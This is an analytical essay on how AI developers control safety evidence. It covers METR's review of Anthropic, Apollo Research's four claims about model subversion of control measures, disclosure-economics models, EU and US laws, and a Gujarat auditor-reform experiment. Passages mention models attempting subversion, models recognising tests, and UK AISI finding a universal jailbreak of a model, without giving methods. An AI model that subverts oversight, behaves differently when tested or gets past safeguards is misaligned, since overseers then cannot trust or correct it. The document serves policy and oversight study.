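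The public can examine the index results. They support some acceleration, but the estimates vary so widely that a reader relying on them alone should be more confident of some increase than of a doubling. Other conclusions are harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted material on that point.

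A reader who suspects that METR is too friendly to Anthropic should discount only its favourable conclusions. Suppose an honest evaluator gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that this evaluator would give a favourable verdict whatever it found. If safety and danger are equally likely beforehand, a favourable verdict raises the probability of safety to 77 percent instead of 90 percent. An unfavourable verdict still raises the probability of danger to 90 percent, because an evaluator that always gives favourable verdicts would never have given it.

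METR published one favorable and one unfavorable conclusion about Anthropic on the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR's independence to accept the first conclusion, but they need much less trust to accept the second. The finding that progress has doubled is harder to classify as favorable or unfavorable, because it may worry regulators but attract investors.

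METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly said in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

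A sceptical reader of the kind Milgrom described would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under two, and would have been about right. Many readers probably found the phrase more reassuring than that. They would have had no way to learn that the figure was close to two without an outsider who had read both versions.

The November report therefore gives the public good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, and that an informed outsider considers a doubling likely. But readers have little published evidence with which to confirm or refute the conclusion that the risk was low, so whether they accept it depends largely on whether they trust METR's judgment.

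### Claims fixed before the work starts

Apollo Research has organised its work at OpenAI around four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
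4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

One advantage of this approach, which disclosure theory makes clear, is that the claims are public from the start, so readers will notice if the final reports omit one. Apollo has promised to list questions it couldn't assess, so it can't replace a hard claim with an easier one unnoticed. The claims also cover different stages of a model's life, and a test of the final checkpoint bears mostly on the second.

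Cotra doubts that checking claims is the most urgent task. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for new evidence, as scientists do. An evaluator that checks only agreed claims could miss a danger that nobody thought to include. However, readers of an open investigation have no list of claims to compare it with, so omissions are harder to notice. An evaluator could do both by choosing a few claims in advance and reserving time for unplanned questions.

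Apollo Research also considers "meta-transparency" essential, meaning the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such disclosure can't make up for evidence that Apollo never saw, but it stops readers from mistaking a narrow search for a thorough one. When Apollo announced the pilot, it told readers that its team would have scoped access. If the agreement forbade such statements, a finding of no subversion could look stronger than it is.

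### Is an unpaid evaluator independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has only about 35 employees, accepts tokens that would be worth millions of dollars, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding through other organisations to donors who have invested in Anthropic. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for the government and has legal powers.

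METR confirms that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it is unlikely to close if one company stops supplying tokens. Access is harder to replace: METR published four assessments of Anthropic's models or risk reports between late September and early November, and it couldn't have done most of this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

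METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that it will publish unwelcome findings despite these ties. But this evidence is incomplete, because readers can't see any criticisms METR may have dropped or softened. METR acknowledges that it left some unflattering claims out of the pilot report, though it says they were weak or marginal.

Written standards cover some conflicts of interest but not others. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A stricter disclosure form could close these gaps. The hope of future access is harder to address because every evaluator that wants to do the work again has it.

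An evaluator is safest from this pressure if the developer can't choose whether to invite it back. The Forum's proposed protection against retaliation would help if someone could enforce it. Without enforcement, a company can give some other reason for not renewing a contract, and outsiders would struggle to tell retaliation from an ordinary change of plans. If the contract had a fixed term of several years, announced at the start, outsiders could at least see when the work ended early.

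### Do companies act on the findings?

An embedded evaluator can usually publish a warning but can't stop a release, so its influence depends on whether others respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of responses to 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 were adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

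The researchers classified 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so the figure may overstate how often they did nothing.

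If a company fixes a fault without saying so, readers can't tell whether the old warning still applies, and other companies don't learn what worked. An evaluator inside the company could check the repair and report on it, which outside researchers often can't do. The contract would have to allow a follow-up visit, like the one Transluce intends to make in early 2027, and let the evaluator publish what it found.

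Governments rarely made up for the missing responses. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a company cited its evaluators as proof of good faith while ignoring their findings. Readers can check for this by asking the company to publish its response to each finding, with a date for fixing the problem or a reason for not fixing it.

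## Can legal duties to test and disclose close the gap?

Legislators could require developers to publish every safety result they have, and developers couldn't opt out as they can when an evaluator's contract comes up for renewal. But a developer could comply with such a law by not producing any results. METR acknowledged in June 2025 that disclosure rules may lead developers to avoid discovering risks.

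### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers a seller who can test a product for free and buyers who can't see whether the seller has tested it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result. The seller can't prove that it never ran the test, so it runs the test and discloses the result.

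If sellers obey a legal duty to disclose, buyers can infer that a silent seller has nothing to hide, so they treat its product as average. A seller content with that has a reason not to test.

In the version of the release example that allows a limited release, the evaluator grants one if the probability of safety is at least 1/2 but below 5/6. A full release is worth 1 to the developer and a limited release 0.7. The developer doesn't know whether its model is safe, but it can find out by running a perfect test that costs 0.1. The evaluator can't see whether the developer has run the test.

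Suppose disclosure is voluntary and the evaluator, believing that nobody tests, grants every silent developer a limited release. A developer that tests in secret can disclose a good result to get a full release, or hide a bad one and keep the limited release. Testing is then worth 0.85 on average, or 0.75 after the cost of the test, compared with 0.7 for not testing. Developers therefore test, and the evaluator learns to refuse those that stay silent. Once it does, testing is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and not testing is worth 0, so every developer tests.

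If the law requires developers to disclose any result they have, an untested model gets a limited release, worth 0.7, while testing is still worth only 0.4. No developer would test, even if the test were free.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | Evaluator's average payoff | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| Duty to disclose any results | No | 0 | 0.7 |
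| Duty to test and to disclose | Yes | 1/2 | 0.4 |

A duty to disclose discourages testing only because an untested model can still get a limited release. In the original release example, the evaluator refuses untested models, so the developer tests with or without the duty. The duty is most likely to discourage testing where developers can sell a model without having to prove anything about it.

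### Is less testing always a loss?

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) took a more favourable view of disclosure duties for sellers. In his model, sellers who are allowed to hide bad results test too much, because some tests only change the price.

Suppose an item is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a test costs 0.1. If nobody can do anything useful with the result, the test is a waste. The seller still tests when disclosure is voluntary, for the same reason as the developer above. Under a duty to disclose, the seller expects an average price of 1/2 whether it tests or not, so it skips the test and saves 0.1. Now suppose a buyer who knows of a fault can repair it and raise the item's value from 0 to 0.3. Testing then raises the average price to 0.65, a gain of 0.15, so the seller tests even under the duty to disclose.

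This result holds only if the seller collects the whole benefit of the information through the price. AI developers don't, because a test that prevents a catastrophe mostly benefits people who are not their customers. Developers therefore have too little reason to pay for such tests.

Shavell also assumed that the seller and the buyer start out equally informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, a homeowner suspects there is water under the house. A surveyor could find out, and whoever owned the house could then repair the damage. Under a duty to disclose, owners who think their houses are sound hire a surveyor to show buyers that they are, while owners who suspect water don't, so that buyers will mistake them for owners of better houses who never had a survey. An AI company whose staff have noticed odd behaviour in a model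 would have the same reason not to investigate it properly.

Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure can do better than a duty to disclose when the extra testing it encourages leads sellers to invest before the sale. This matters for AI because a developer that discovers a flaw can fix it before release, even if it tells nobody.

They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the contract is signed. This encourages more testing than requiring disclosure beforehand, but less than leaving disclosure voluntary. For an AI model, the equivalent would be disclosure after release, which would help people who need to protect themselves but not an evaluator deciding whether to approve the model.

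Under a duty to disclose, the public therefore sees a larger share of test results, but fewer developers test. Suppose half of all models are safe, and 60 of 100 developers test when disclosure is voluntary but only 30 test when it is required. Under the voluntary rule, developers publish 30 good results and hide 30 bad ones. Under the duty, they publish 15 good results and 15 bad ones.

An evaluator that refuses untested models would prefer the voluntary rule, because only proof of safety changes its decision. If companies can release models without approval, the 15 published warnings may be worth more. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) that either rule can be better for society.

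Liability for harm can remove part of the problem. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome if firms must compensate customers for all harm, even when the firms were careful. Customers then don't need to know the risk, just as they wouldn't with a full warranty, and firms that know it include it in their prices. The result doesn't hold if firms are liable only when they were careless, or if they can't pay in full.

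### Adding a duty to test

In the example, a duty to test as well as disclose restores the evaluator's payoff of 1/2. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also make them disclose it. In practice, regulators know too little to regulate information gathering well. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is.

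If the law only requires a test, a developer can choose an easy one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who chooses a test in private. The test sometimes yields no usable result, so the seller can hide a failure by claiming to have no result. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result. Under these conditions, sellers choosing among simple pass/fail tests pick ones that are too easy to pass.

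Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each test has a three in four chance of yielding a result. The seller sets the pass mark at 1/3, which is buyers' estimate of quality when the seller discloses nothing. If a regulator raised the mark to 1/2, the average squared error of buyers' estimates would fall by about 18 percent. A minimum standard can therefore make results more informative without requiring any seller to publish a failure.

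Heavier penalties for hiding results are a less reliable remedy. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017) notes that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what it knows or by not finding out, and finds that higher penalties can reduce disclosure.

### What do current laws require?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to limiting all three ways a developer controls the evidence: test access, the choice of model version and documentation. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and try to make them misbehave.

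Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information, which on its own could discourage testing. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if a seller must truthfully answer the question "Did you investigate and get bad news?", voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory in effect. Article 55 reduces the risk of discouraging testing by making it a duty.

Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission can use this power when documents are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act doesn't require it to test every model before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever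 is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They needn't do so if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk. After release, they must give suitable evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the EU's AI Act but can show in other ways that it does.

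California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly limits developers' control over what they document. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can meet this last requirement by saying so.

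SB 53 also requires a form of redaction statement. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which outsiders can rarely test for. However, each company writes its own framework, so it has considerable freedom to decide which tests it must run and report.

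New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Selective documentation is riskier for a company when an auditor can compare its published account with its records.

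| Rule | Test access | Model version | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts can demand access | The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code | The Commission can demand documents |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators take part, with exceptions | Access after release to the version with the fewest safeguards | Companies report to the EU's AI Office |
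| California SB 53 | No right for outsiders | A substantially modified model needs a new report | Published frameworks and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | No right for outsiders | No right to test a chosen version | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only as far as the audit includes testing | Only as far as the audit includes testing | Independent audits from 2028 |

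The American state laws would make it harder for a company to misdescribe its tests, but they mostly let the company decide who else may test and which version they may test. None of these laws requires a register of test runs.

### Government testers without legal powers

The British government's institute, AISI, and its American counterpart have tested models through voluntary agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for joint research and access to major new models before and after release. Voluntary agreements gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

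When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious cyberattack jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version.

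The institute had therefore found a flaw in one configuration, but the public could rely only on OpenAI's statements about the configuration on sale. Transformer notes that the new safeguards may work well, but objects that companies don't have to listen to evaluators or let them check a fix. Giving evaluators a legal right to retest the final version before release would address the second objection.

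### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Laws that require outside audits often let companies choose and pay the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required such audits since 1996 of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory must hire a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year and send a report to the state regulator.

An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

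Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
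- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at factories under the old rules. There, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard, and many of these fell just below the limit. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the engineers did.

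The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors' readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system, closing at least half of the gap. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms working under both systems at once, so the change in incentives seems to have mattered more than the choice of honest firms.

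The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to lose from accurate reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity, for extreme violations.

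The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. An auditor whose readings were checked would still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their own auditors. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

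### Would the same reform work for AI?

The easiest part of the reform to transfer is taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. If a public body assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access, the developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back.

Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and their work was fairly standard. Few organisations can examine the internals of a leading AI model, and they specialise in different risks. If only three were qualified, a developer could still try to win the goodwill of all of them. A random draw might also assign an expert on biological weapons to test a model for sabotage. Governments may have to fund training for new evaluators before random assignment can work.

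Repeat checks also deter less when there are few audits. If an auditor falsified ten pollution readings, and each had a 20 percent chance of a repeat check, there was an 89 percent chance that engineers would repeat at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that makes one major assessment a year would have only a 20 percent chance of being checked that year. Regulators could make up for this by checking every assessment of the most capable models.

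Repeat checks are also harder to interpret for AI evaluations than they were in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment. Two honest teams of AI evaluators may disagree because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities, or because the developer changed the model between their tests. If honest evaluators disagreed with a repeat check 30 percent of the time and biased ones 60 percent of the time, a disagreement would only double the odds of bias, which is too little to justify cutting an evaluator's pay.

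A regulator could narrow this uncertainty by making the developer preserve complete logs and the exact model version tested. A second team could then rerun the fixed tests and check whether the first team reported the results accurately. The regulator would still have to judge whether those tests were good enough, and rewarding evaluators when their results match the second team's might discourage them from looking for unusual dangers.

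Factories knew when the auditors would visit and could run their filters that day, but they had no warning of the repeat checks. Unannounced checks of an AI company's internal logs would have a similar advantage over a scheduled test, especially if the model can recognise the test.

In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to punish offenders. Governments have seldom acted on AI evaluators' findings. A law that improved evaluators' incentives but attached no consequences to their findings would copy only part of the Gujarat system.

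### The case against stronger duties

Testing and disclosure cost money, and some of that money would buy little useful information. If the perfect test in the earlier example cost 0.6 instead of 0.1, no developer would run it voluntarily. A duty to test would then cost the developer more than the evaluator gained. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a survey of the research, reports a similar finding by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that mandatory disclosure does more harm than good if sellers stay silent only because disclosure is expensive.

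This objection is weaker for the largest AI companies. A thorough audit might cost several million dollars a year, or about 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties in California and New York. The people an unsafe model could harm also get none of the money a company saves by avoiding the audit. The same audit could ruin a small developer, which is a good reason to have a threshold.

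The risk of leaks grows with the number of people who have access, which is mainly a reason not to publish dangerous details or make extra copies of a model's weights. A law can instead require that evaluators work on the company's premises, or that companies report confidentially to a regulator, as the European rules and California's summaries of internal risks partly do. The regulator then has to protect its files as securely as the companies protect theirs, and not every government office could guarantee that.

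Rules that require weak tests are a more serious problem. Dranove and Jin describe evidence that publishing hospital report cards encouraged doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have lowered their scores. They also cite theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality invest in it and neglect the rest. A developer legally required to publish its results on specified cyberattack tests might similarly move staff away from studying sabotage.

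AI tests also go out of date faster than laws do. By early 2026, for example, a law that named particular tests might have required Anthropic to keep running ones that were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. The European Act avoids this by referring to the state of the art and leaving the details to a code that is easier to revise. But a company can then argue that its own easy test meets the standard, and the regulator needs enough expertise to show that it doesn't.
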